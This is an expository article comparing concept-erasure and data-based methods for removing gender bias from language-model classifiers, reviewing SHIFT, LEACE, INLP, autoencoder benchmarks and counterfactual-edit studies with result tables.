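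That is a fair objection to training on the models' answers. If a model already gives the same answer for both versions of a scenario, a loss that compares the answers is close to zero and provides no useful training signal. But the vectors for the two versions differ, or there would have been no direction to find. Fine-tuning with a penalty on that difference would use the same information as the edit and could be tested on the same résumés.

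## Which approach performs better when both have the same information?

On the nurse-and-professor test, deleting gendered words works about as well as SHIFT. Hardly anyone has compared targeted and data-based methods directly on other tests, and in the few comparisons that exist, the better method depends on the concept and the measure.

A fair comparison gives both methods the same labels, the same knowledge of the misleading cue and the same access to counterexamples, such as male nurses. Differences in this information can matter more than the choice of method. An engineer can train a classifier on balanced data if they have a few hundred labeled male nurses and female professors, but needs a more sophisticated method if they have none.

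Both methods should also get the same amount of tuning. If someone tries a method at six layers and reports the one that does best on the balanced test set, the method has benefited from labeled counterexamples, even without training on them.

The table shows what the main methods need in addition to profession labels.

| Method | Gender labels | Knowledge of the cue | Real counterexamples | Other resources |
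|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or swapping gendered words | No | Yes | No | A word list |
| Balancing the examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| LEACE or INLP fitted on the biographies | Yes | Yes | Yes, to separate gender from profession | None |
| Projecting out a direction from paired sentences | No | Yes | No | Sentence pairs |
| SHIFT | No | No | No | Autoencoders and a person's judgment |
| SHIFT with features chosen by a gender probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Autoencoders |

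Deletion and SHIFT are the easiest pair to compare, because neither uses gender labels or counterexamples, although only deletion requires knowing the cue.

### Deleting words or ablating features

In 2025, Tim Hua re-examined the SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M. Hua deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a linear classifier on the usual male professors and female nurses. With vectors from layer 1, the classifier was 93.7% accurate on the balanced test set and 89.2% in the worst group. These scores are almost identical to those of SHIFT with retraining, but Hua did not use autoencoders.

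Hua also left the text unchanged and ablated only some of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues judged irrelevant. Ten of these are at the embedding layer.

| Removed | Classifier's layer | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words | 4 | 86.5% | Not reported |
| 10 features at the embedding layer | 4 | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 features at later points | 4 | 84% | 58.5% |
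| All 55 features | 4 | 88.5% | 76% |

Deletion trains its classifier after removing the words, so it should be compared with SHIFT after retraining. At layer 4, the layer used in the original SHIFT experiment, retrained SHIFT is ahead by 6.6 points. Deletion matches it only when the classifier uses an earlier layer, and deletion's best result comes from layer 1.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on how an engineer would choose the layer. The confounded biographies can't guide that choice, because a classifier that relies on gender does as well on them as one that relies on profession. If layer 1 was chosen for its accuracy on the balanced biographies, deletion used information that SHIFT didn't. But an engineer could reasonably pick an early layer in advance, since words such as "patients" and "dissertation" identify these professions without much context. SHIFT might also do better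 at another layer, but Hua reports no such test. The results suggest that the two methods are roughly equal on this task, but they don't show that deletion is better.

Deletion may do worse at layer 4 because Hua's list leaves other clues to gender in the text. For example, one nurse's biography in the dataset gives her first name as Alison and calls her "the mother of two". By layer 4, the network has had more layers in which to combine such clues into a clear gender signal.

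The ablation results suggest that SHIFT was doing something close to word deletion. Ablating only the ten embedding-layer features, which depend only on individual words, closed 76% of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and the oracle. Ablating the other 45 features closed 71%, and ablating all 55 closed 86%, so the two sets mostly remove the same information. This is expected if the later features get their information about gender from the same pronouns and titles.

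Hua concluded that the dataset is too easy to test a method like SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. An autoencoder that had learned only features for particular words would have passed. The task hardly even requires a language model. Hua trained classifiers on only the embedding layer of another model. The oracle classifier was 89% accurate, and one trained on the confounded biographies without gendered words was 92.7% accurate. Since a classifier trained on confounded data beat the oracle in that run, differences of a few points in these experiments shouldn't be given much weight.

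The same problem appears in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which uses pairs of professions from Bias in Bios to test a training method that looks for cues that stay reliable across datasets. The words associated with each profession predicted it so well that the researchers had to give 25% of the training biographies the wrong profession label to make gender a competitive cue. A dataset that needs this much relabeling is poorly suited to revealing differences between good methods.

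Sam Marks, one of the inventors of SHIFT, agreed with the main criticism. In a reply to Hua, Marks distinguished showing that a method works as intended from showing that it beats simpler alternatives. SHIFT did work as intended on this task, since retraining the classifier didn't bring the bias back. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that SHIFT beats simpler alternatives, and Marks thinks researchers often underrate the importance of showing this.

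Marks considers it shaky to defend SHIFT by arguing that deletion would fail on harder tasks and that there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail there. If SHIFT succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it may fail on the same tasks as deletion. Marks took the results without embedding features as "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally, and thought that only experiments on other tasks could settle the question.

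SHIFT's ability to expose an unknown cue, which Marks mentioned as a more minor point, would be a real advantage in practice. The nurse-and-professor experiment barely tests this ability, because everyone involved knew that the cue was gender. A better test would be to hide a cue in the training data and see whether people who don't know about it can find it from the features. Even if SHIFT revealed the cue, deleting the relevant words might then be the easiest way to remove it.

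### Autoencoders on a wider set of tasks

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT so that they could test many autoencoders. They scored each feature by

attribution = (d · P) × (average activation with the concept − average activation without it)

Here d is the feature's direction and P is the list of the classifier's weights. The product d · P is how much one unit of activation changes the classifier's output. If d · P is 0.5, and the feature's average activation is 3 in women's biographies and 1 in men's, the attribution is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A feature that is equally active in both has an attribution of zero, however much it affects the output.

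A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judged what each high-scoring feature was about, in place of a human. The researchers compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also tried choosing features with a gender probe, which is faster.

An appendix to the paper contains the result that Hua later replicated. On Pythia-70M, the biased classifier identified 59% of professions correctly. The table shows its accuracy after ablating gender features in different places. The standard autoencoders are the older kind that Marks and colleagues used. A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the most active features.

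| Autoencoders used | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, embedding and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Standard, embedding only | 86% |
| Standard, layers 0–4 | 84% |
| Standard, layers 3–4 | 81% |
| One TopK autoencoder at layer 4 | 90% |

The last row is the best evidence that SHIFT doesn't depend on the embedding layer. A single newer autoencoder, placed where the classifier reads the vectors, did better than the whole set of older ones and better than Hua's deletion at the same layer (86.5%), even without retraining the classifier. But a layer 4 feature can still be active mainly on "she", so this doesn't prove that the autoencoder found anything more abstract than gendered words. Karvonen and colleagues also trained many autoencoders and, in a related table, report only the best accuracy on balanced data, so some of the lead over deletion could come from that kind of selection.

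The same paper shows how much the results depend on the starting classifier. On balanced data, a confounded classifier's accuracies on gender and profession can average at most 75%, because any prediction for a male nurse or female professor is correct for only one of the two. On Pythia-70M, the classifier for nurses and professors scored 77% on gender and 72% on profession. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 64% on gender and 86% on profession, so there was much less gender bias to remove.

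Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task for Gemma. They ablated profession features, which raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered accuracy on profession from 86% to 65%. They also found that training the classifier on larger batches made it nearly ignore gender. Two papers can thus use the same biographies and language model but start with classifiers that differ greatly in bias, so it is risky to compare a baseline from one paper with a method from the other.

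The paper's other dataset, Amazon product reviews, is a more promising test. Its two concepts are the product's category and whether the review is positive. In a confounded version, all the book reviews might be positive and all the CD reviews negative. Words like "great" and "terrible" are easy to delete, but "it broke after two days" is negative without containing any word that obviously belongs on a list of words to delete. A method that only removes particular words should therefore do worse here than on biographies.

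Karvonen and colleagues ran this test only on Gemma-2-2B, because Pythia-70M was bad at recognizing product categories. As with the biographies, TopK and another newer kind of autoencoder outperformed the standard kind. Marks suggested the task for comparing SHIFT with word deletion, but Karvonen and colleagues compared autoencoders only with one another.

### The removal test in SAEBench

*SAEBench* turned this procedure into a standard test called *spurious correlation removal*. It uses four pairs of professions, such as surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of product categories. The score is

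S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where each A is the accuracy on balanced data of the classifier named in the subscript. A score of 0 means that the ablation didn't help, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap to the oracle. On this scale, the original SHIFT result for Pythia-70M would score 0.86 before retraining and 1.00 after it. Word deletion at the same layer would score 0.79.

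The main results come from ablating the 20 features with the highest attributions. On Gemma-2-2B, the best scores came from Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and detailed features at the same time. Most other kinds of autoencoder did worse as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. The researchers suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so ablating 20 of them removes less of the concept. Matryoshka autoencoders had no advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

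These scores rank autoencoders against each other but don't show whether anyone should use one to remove gender. The test chooses features with a gender probe, which relies on gender labels, so a fair baseline could use those labels too, for instance by balancing the data or fitting LEACE within each profession. *SAEBench* reports that baseline methods outperform autoencoders on several of its tasks.

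The scores themselves may also be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the benchmark, which Chanin had helped create. The audit used artificial vectors built from known features, which made it possible to construct a perfect autoencoder. When the removal test ablated ten features, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. When it ablated 50 or more, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. On a real language model, the scores of two of four autoencoders fell during training, even with only ten features ablated.

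A likely reason is that a perfect autoencoder represents a simple concept with one feature. A test that ablates ten features must then remove nine others, some of which the classifier may need. An autoencoder that spreads the concept over ten features would lose less. Chanin recommends against using the test. A higher score on *SAEBench* is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder separates gender from profession more cleanly. This problem doesn't undermine the SHIFT results on biographies, because they measure the accuracy of an actual classifier.

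### An earlier comparison of INLP and word swapping

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared an eraser, INLP, with a data-based method, counterfactual data augmentation, on general-purpose language models. Both methods started from English Wikipedia and lists of gendered words, so they had similar information. For INLP, they trained classifiers to tell whether a sentence contained male words, female words or neither. For counterfactual data augmentation, they swapped the gendered words and trained the model further on the altered text.

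They measured bias with SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. SEAT measures how strongly a model's vectors associate gender with stereotyped topics such as career and family, and 0 is ideal. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs give the share of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an anti-stereotyped one, and 50% is ideal. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

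| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.3% | 57.3% | 4.5 |
| BERT with swapping | 0.722 | 59.6% | 56.1% | 4.1 |
| BERT with INLP | 0.204 | 57.3% | 51.2% | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.7% | 56.9% | 30.2 |
| GPT-2 with swapping | 0.480 | 64.0% | 56.9% | 35.3 |
| GPT-2 with INLP | 0.119 | 60.2% | 53.4% | 42.5 |

INLP had a lower bias score than swapping in every comparison, but its advantage is hard to interpret because it also raised perplexity by about 40% in both models. Meade and colleagues point out that a model that chose between the sentences at random would get a perfect 50%, so a method can seem to reduce bias just by making the model worse at language. Some of the differences are also small. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a test of about 262 sentence pairs for gender. If so, INLP changed BERT's preference in a net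 16 pairs and swapping in a net 3.

For race and religion, swapping seemed to do better. On SEAT, it reduced GPT-2's score for race from 0.448 to 0.139 and for religion from 0.376 to 0.138, while INLP changed each score by only 0.001. On CrowS-Pairs, INLP raised BERT's racial bias from 62.3% to 68.0%, while swapping lowered it to 56.7%. An eraser that works for gender may therefore do little for another concept, at least when the engineer uses word lists to find the directions.

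However, another of their results suggests that the swaps themselves had little effect on GPT-2. Meade and colleagues also trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia sentences with more *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They tested this as a separate debiasing method, but it can also serve as a rough control for swapping. On SEAT, it gave GPT-2 scores of 0.476 for gender, 0.162 for race and 0.134 for religion, compared with 0.480, 0.139 and 0.138 for swapping. Most of the change, whether an improvement or not, therefore seems to come from the additional training. A fair test would compare swapping with equally long training on the original sentences.

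The damage to perplexity mattered less when models were then fine-tuned for a specific task. On a set of language-understanding tasks, BERT averaged 77.7% without debiasing, 77.5% with swapping and 76.8% with INLP. GPT-2 did slightly better with either method than with neither. Fine-tuning can restore useful information that a method removed, but it could also restore information about gender.

Self-Debias was the most consistent method in the survey, though it neither erases a concept from representations nor changes the training data. It prompts a model to produce biased text and then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt made more likely. It reduced the StereoSet score for gender, race and religion in both BERT and GPT-2. Because it affects only the text a model writes, it can't remove gender from vectors that a separate classifier uses.

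Research on *steering*, or changing a model so that its answers include a chosen concept, also suggests that simple baselines are hard to beat. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tuned each method separately on two Gemma models. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894, three kinds of fine-tuning averaged 0.615 to 0.741, and sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165.

### Comparisons from 2026

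Direct comparisons between erasers and data-based methods are still rare in 2026. Saillenfest compared MUtE only with erasers. Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings, covering both language models and celebrity photographs, but also compared it only with other erasers. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* leaves word deletion out of its comparison with SHIFT. The hiring experiment did not test fine-tuning on the scenarios that supplied the gender direction.

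Some newer work moves to harder problems. Hua suggested trying SHIFT on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and may favor answers for the wrong reasons. *SteerRM* (2026) uses autoencoder features to reduce such biases, including preferences for certain formatting and styles. For formatting, an obvious data-based baseline is to strip it from the answers before scoring them. Style would be a better test, because deleting a few symbols doesn't remove it.

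*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) presents a data-based method that leaves the classifier unchanged. Another language model writes a version of each new biography for each gender, keeping everything else the same. The classifier predicts the profession from each version, and the method averages the predictions. It needs no labels and no access to the classifier's internals, so it works where an engineer can't install an eraser.

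Suppose 90% of the nurses and 10% of the professors in the training data are women. Under the paper's assumptions, the female version of a biography then multiplies the odds of "nurse" by 9, and the male version divides them by 9. If the rest of the text makes the odds 4 to 1, or 80%, the classifier gives the female version 97% and the male version 31%. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 64%, which is lower than the correct 80% but is the same whichever gender the original biography had. Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights like these always rank biographies correctly by how likely they are to be a nurse's, even when the probabilities are off.

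To correct the probabilities, the method can give more weight to the version of the text to which the language model assigns a higher probability. In the example, the right weights are 74% for the female version and 26% for the male one, which brings the average back to 80%. This works only if the model's probabilities match the training data and the edited versions are equally natural. The researchers therefore run three checks on unlabeled test data and go back to equal weights if any check fails.

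On two text classification benchmarks and six language models, the method outperformed approaches that recalibrate a model's predictions, and it often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. This makes it a strong candidate for a fair comparison with an eraser.

However, the theory requires every combination of gender and profession to occur in the training data. If there are no male nurses, the factor of 9 in the example becomes infinite. A classifier that had learned this pattern perfectly would call every female version a nurse and every male version a professor, so averaging the two would give 50% for everybody. Hua and Marks used this kind of data, so this method's results can't be ranked against those for deletion and SHIFT.

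## Does erasure act like a real change of gender in the text?

Erasing gender from a vector often changes a model's output by a different amount than rewriting the text with the other gender would. This matters most to people who use erasure to measure how much a model relies on gender.

Researchers can compare the effect of erasing gender from a representation with the effect of changing it in the text by using datasets that contain both original texts and edited versions. The main tests described here date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used small models such as BERT, so their exact figures may not hold for current models.

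### Measuring the effect of a real change

Let N(x) be the list of probabilities that a classifier gives for a text x, and let x′ be the same text with only the concept changed. The effect of the concept on that text is

effect = N(x′) − N(x)

The average effect is the mean over many texts. To estimate the effect with an eraser, researchers replace N(x′) with the classifier's output after erasure. The error is the distance between the estimate and the true effect, also averaged over many texts.

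Here is an invented example with three professions:

| Version of the biography | Nurse | Physician | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about a woman | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Rewritten, about a man | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Original with gender erased | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The true effect is (−15, +10, +5) percentage points, and the eraser's estimate is (−10, +5, +5). The straight-line distance between them is √(5² + 5² + 0²), or about 7 points. The two vectors point in almost the same direction (cosine 0.98), but the estimate is about a third shorter than the true effect.

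An estimate can be too small even when the eraser works perfectly, because removing gender is a smaller change than switching it. Suppose gender adds 1 to a classifier's score for women and subtracts 1 for men. Switching the gender changes the score by 2, while erasing it changes the score by only 1, so the estimate would be half the effect of a switch.

### Sentences with known counterparts

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset in which every sentence has an exact counterpart of the other gender. A classifier has to identify the mood in sentences such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". The counterpart replaces "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he". Another counterpart changes only the race that the name suggests. The dataset has 33,738 sentences made from 42 templates, and the researchers varied how strongly gender or race was correlated with mood.

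Their method, also called CausaLM, trains BERT further on its usual tasks and adds two classifiers. One predicts gender, and the training changes BERT so that this classifier fails. The other predicts race, and the training helps it succeed, so that BERT doesn't lose information about race along with gender. The quantity to minimize is

usual loss + race loss − λ × gender loss

The researchers then trained one mood classifier on the ordinary BERT and another on the altered one, and compared their predictions. They measured an effect by adding the absolute changes in the probabilities. In the example above, the true effect would be 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30.

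| Concept | Correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM's estimate | INLP's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.039. INLP's estimate for gender was more than double the true effect, and where race had almost no effect, its estimate was about 42 times too high. Feder and colleagues suggest that this is because INLP does nothing to protect other information. They also ran it with its default settings, so it might have done better with tuning.

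CausaLM's success is less convincing than it looks in the table. CausaLM measures the true effect by switching gender but estimates it by removing gender, so an accurate estimate might well be about half as large as the true effect. Adding up absolute changes also hides their direction. If the switch makes "joy" less likely and the erasure makes it equally more likely, the two effects look the same. And two classifiers trained separately will differ somewhat even if gender has no effect.

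A test on product and film reviews avoids the first problem, because its true edit deletes all the adjectives. When the researchers left the correlation between adjectives and sentiment unchanged, the true effect was 0.397 and CausaLM's estimate was 0.385. This is better evidence for the method, although deleting adjectives can make a review ungrammatical.

The same experiments cast doubt on using true-positive-rate gaps to measure how much a model uses gender. When the correlation between gender and mood went from none to strong, the true effect of gender rose from 0.086 to 0.210, but the gap was 0.003 in both cases. Gender can change a classifier's confidence without changing its answer, and the gap depends only on the answers.

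### Edits by people and by language models

Gender is easy to switch in templates but harder to switch in real text. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) therefore paid people to edit restaurant reviews, though the concepts they changed were food, service, ambiance and noise rather than gender. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", an editor might make the waiter friendly or remove the mention of the waiter, and leave the rest alone. The 2,299 original reviews grew to 15,089 texts. Five people checked each text, and the majority label matched the intended change for 99% of the edits.

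They then trained classifiers to predict a review's star rating and tested how well different methods could estimate the effect of each edit. One simple baseline replaces the edited review with a real review that has the same four aspect labels. Another fits a small model that predicts the classifier's output from the aspect labels alone.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to make the edits instead, telling it which aspect to change and which to keep. They also trained a smaller model, T5, on human edits and developed a better way to find similar reviews.

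The table gives the errors for BERT, where lower is better. The overall error is the straight-line distance from the example above.

| Method | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Abraham and colleagues |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | Abraham and colleagues |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | Abraham and colleagues |
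| Similar real review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | Abraham and colleagues |
| Small model using aspect labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | Abraham and colleagues |
| Similar real review, improved search | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.39 | Gat and colleagues |
| Edit by ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 | Gat and colleagues |
| Edit by trained T5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | Gat and colleagues |

In the first study, INLP found the direction of the effect about as well as any method, but it estimated the size worse than a random guess. With GPT-2, it was no better than chance at finding the direction either. CausaLM, which had been so accurate on the template sentences, was only slightly better than random guessing overall.

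The comparison is partly unfair to both erasers, because they can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Their estimate is the same whether an editor changed the service from bad to good or removed the complaint about it. One estimate can't match both edits, because the first raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average and the second raised it by 0.89.

Language-model edits had roughly half the error of INLP. Gat and colleagues didn't rerun the erasers, but the simple search for a similar review had an overall error of 0.81 in both studies, so a rough comparison seems reasonable. Averaging the results of ten generated edits reduced the error further, to 0.42 for ChatGPT and 0.36 for T5.

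Searching for a similar review can be up to a thousand times faster than generating one, but its accuracy depends on what the collection contains. When the researchers added the human edits to the collection, the error of their improved search fell from 0.70 to 0.14. Even human edits aren't a perfect standard, because two people who edited the same review with the same goal didn't always produce the same rating, though the ratings usually differed by no more than one star.

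Gat and colleagues also prove that, on average, approximate counterfactuals rank concepts correctly by the size of their effects. The proof assumes that errors in the generated texts average out to zero in the classifier's output, which is a strong assumption for gender. If a language model tends to give the male version of a biography a better degree, averaging over more examples won't remove the error.

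Their second dataset shows how this might happen. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite tweets as if the writer had a different age, gender or job. To make a tweet about feminism sound like a teenage girl's, GPT-4 began it with "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". If this edit changes a classifier's prediction, the cause may be GPT-4's stereotype of how girls write. ChatGPT's edits again had about half the error of the improved search, but GPT-4 had written the reference versions, so the lower error may just reflect similarities in how the two models write.

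Counterfactual texts can also teach a model how to edit vectors. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to imitate a classifier's output on both the original and the edited text. One version receives the change as part of its input, and the other as a change to its internal vectors. The two versions explained the classifier about equally well on CEBaB. Gat and colleagues note a drawback, which is that every classifier needs its own imitator.

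### Erasing a property to see whether a model uses it

Erasure can't always be compared with edited text. For example, nobody can rewrite an English sentence so that its words have no part of speech. To find out whether BERT uses such properties, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021. They erased the property with INLP, ran the rest of the network and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words.

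Deleting directions can reduce a network's performance whatever those directions encode, so they used two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions. If performance drops as much, the original drop is not evidence that the property matters. The second gives the property back to the network as an explicit label and trains the later layers to use it. If performance recovers, the original predictions probably depended on the property itself.

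The LEACE paper extends this to every layer, which it calls *concept scrubbing*. Erasing part of speech at a single layer may not be enough, because later layers can work it out again from the surrounding words. Scrubbing therefore goes through the network in order:

1. Fit an eraser on the vectors at the first layer and apply it.
2. Run the next layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new eraser on the output, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

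This way, each eraser is fitted to vectors that already reflect the earlier edits. Belrose and colleagues did this in the LLaMA experiment described earlier, where erasing part of speech greatly increased prediction error but deleting random directions did not.

The random control shows that the damage doesn't come just from having fewer dimensions, but it is weaker evidence that losing part-of-speech information alone causes it. In a vector with 4,096 entries, 17 random directions contain only about 0.4% of the variance on average. The directions that distinguish nouns from verbs may contain much more, and may also carry some information about what the words mean. A stricter control would delete other directions that contain as much variance.

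### Removing a value or changing it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that researchers should change a property instead of removing it. They had BERT choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They edited BERT's vectors to remove or change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and checked whether the number of the other noun, "keys", stayed the same.

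They scored each edit with probes trained on unedited vectors. Let p be the probability that the probe gives to "plural" after an edit to a singular subject. *Completeness* is then

changing singular to plural: p

removing the number: 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

A perfect change gives p = 1, and a perfect removal gives p = 0.5. *Selectivity* is how little the probe's prediction for the other noun changes. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either is low. The table shows results at BERT's last layer, using each method's most reliable setting.

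| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Removes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Changes, using linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes, using a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it moves each vector to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting their directions. BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time before the edit. After it, BERT chose the wrong one almost every time in most settings, as it should if the edit works like replacing "boy" with "boys". In BERT's first nine layers, gradient-based edits such as FGSM were more reliable than AlterRep, while the two removal methods were the least reliable at nearly every layer.

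Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it creates vectors that no sentence could produce. For example, English has no form of "boy" that is neither singular nor plural. A network's later layers have never received such a vector, so their output may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the absence of the property.

However, their scores don't prove that grammatical number was still readable. A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe's probability was about 33 points away from 50% on average, and the formula treats confident right and wrong answers the same. Since the researchers didn't retrain the probes after the edit, a probe could be confident about an unfamiliar vector that contains no information about number. Canby and colleagues think unfamiliar vectors are a likely cause of the low scores.

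This is a serious problem for anyone who studies a frozen network by putting the edited vector back into it. It matters much less to an engineer who trains a new classifier on erased vectors, because the classifier can adapt to them during training.

The objection is also weaker for gender than for grammatical number, because gender-neutral text exists. A biography can use "this person" and "their degree", so an eraser could be designed to produce the vectors that such biographies have. A neutral rewrite would then be a fairer reference for removal than a gender-swapped one. To reproduce a swap, the edit should move a woman's vector to where a comparable man's would be.

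### Turning edited vectors back into text

Another way to find side effects is to turn the edited vector into text and read it. This requires a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct a text from its vector. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues produced counterfactual texts from linearly edited vectors this way in 2025.

Saillenfest did the same with MUtE on 628 short biographies from Bias in Bios. MUtE can erase gender or turn a woman's vector into a man's. The table compares the decoded texts with biographies whose gendered words had been swapped by rules. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

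| Source of the vector | Gendered words that match the new gender | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The swapped biography itself | 98% | 78.7 |
| Original plus the average difference between the groups | 46% | 61.0 |
| Original adjusted to the other group's average and covariance | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |

MUtE changed gender more reliably than the two simpler edits, but it also changed much more of the other content. One original text described a man with a bachelor's degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. In MUtE's version, "she" went to Mercyhurst College in South Carolina and earned her doctorate at "Eric University in Pennsylvania". The second of the simpler edits kept both institutions but began with "He received her BA".

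Saillenfest argues that the simpler edits overlap more with the reference because they change too little. That explains part of the difference, but a correct swap also changes only a few words. The first row shows that, given the right vector, the decoder can produce a text with the right gender and a high overlap. MUtE's vectors must therefore differ from the right ones in ways that matter, though the decoder may exaggerate small differences.

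The edited vectors can still be useful as training data. Saillenfest trained a profession classifier on 50,000 original vectors and a counterpart of the other gender for each. The true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.171 to 0.105, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%. Training on MUtE's erased vectors gave a slightly smaller gap, 0.091, but an accuracy of only 70.2%. For this purpose, imperfect counterparts seem better than removing gender altogether.

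Researchers can also edit the model that writes the text. A new biography from the edited model may differ from the original in ways unrelated to gender, because language models choose words partly at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) separates this randomness from the model's probabilities. Its method works out which random numbers could have produced the original text and reuses them with the edited model. The differences between the two texts then come from the edit, so a reader can see whether it changed only the pronouns or also the person's career.

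## When should a targeted method do better than a data-based one?

A targeted method is most likely to do better when engineers can't fix the problem with better training data, as Sam Marks, one of the inventors of SHIFT, argued in 2025. If people can trigger an unwanted behavior and recognize it, they can label examples and train the model on them. Ordinary machine learning is best at this kind of problem, so Marks expects methods based on understanding a model's internals to do worse than good training there. For example, an engineer could use demonstrations of flattery to find a "sycophancy" direction in a chatbot and subtract it, but could also use them to train the chatbot directly. The steering results for Gemma, where prompting and fine-tuning easily beat sparse autoencoders, fit this prediction.

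According to Marks, a targeted method could do better when engineers can't collect the examples that would correct the model, or can't tell whether the model handles those examples well. Even then, Marks recommends first trying harder to get the data, because this is often simpler. A targeted method can also do better when nobody knows what the misleading cue is, when the cue doesn't correspond to particular words, or when nobody can retrain the model.

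The argument concerns methods such as SHIFT, in which a person interprets what the model computes. It is weaker for an eraser such as LEACE, because an engineer with the labels and counterexamples that LEACE needs could balance the data instead. Marks also left the hiring experiment off the list of promising applications, partly because there might be a strong ordinary baseline that nobody had thought of.

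### Two classifiers that agree on all the available data

In 2024, Marks stated the core problem formally. Let D be all the inputs a classifier should handle, and Dₐ the ambiguous part of D for which labeled examples exist. Two classifiers are *behaviorally identical* on Dₐ if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in Dₐ

The task is to work out whether C₁ or C₂ is more accurate on D, without any labeled example on which they disagree. In the nurse-and-professor test, C₁ could identify professions and C₂ could identify genders, and they would agree on the whole training set.

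The two classifiers give the same answers in Dₐ, so no test based on those answers can tell them apart. The training loss doesn't distinguish them either, so ordinary training tends to produce whichever one the network learns more easily. To choose between them, an engineer has to either examine how they reach their answers or bring in other information.

In the hard form of the problem, the engineer can use unrelated text but has no inputs from D outside Dₐ. SHIFT solved a case of this kind using autoencoders trained on general text. The relaxed form adds unlabeled inputs from the rest of D, such as biographies of male nurses that don't state the profession.

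The relaxed form doesn't necessarily call for a targeted method. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a training method called DivDis, which works in two stages:

1. Train a network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head has to predict the training labels correctly, but on the unlabeled examples, a penalty pushes the heads' predictions toward statistical independence. One head might then learn profession and another gender.
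2. Label a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

"Diversify and Disambiguate" tests its method, DivDis, on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, using only training pictures in which the background matches the bird. An ordinary pair of models had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and DivDis reached 82.4%. With only four labels for choosing a head, DivDis beat two methods that trained on 128 labeled counterexamples. One added the counterexamples to the training set, and the other used a balanced set to retrain the last layer. However, DivDis had an advantage because it also used many unlabeled pictures.

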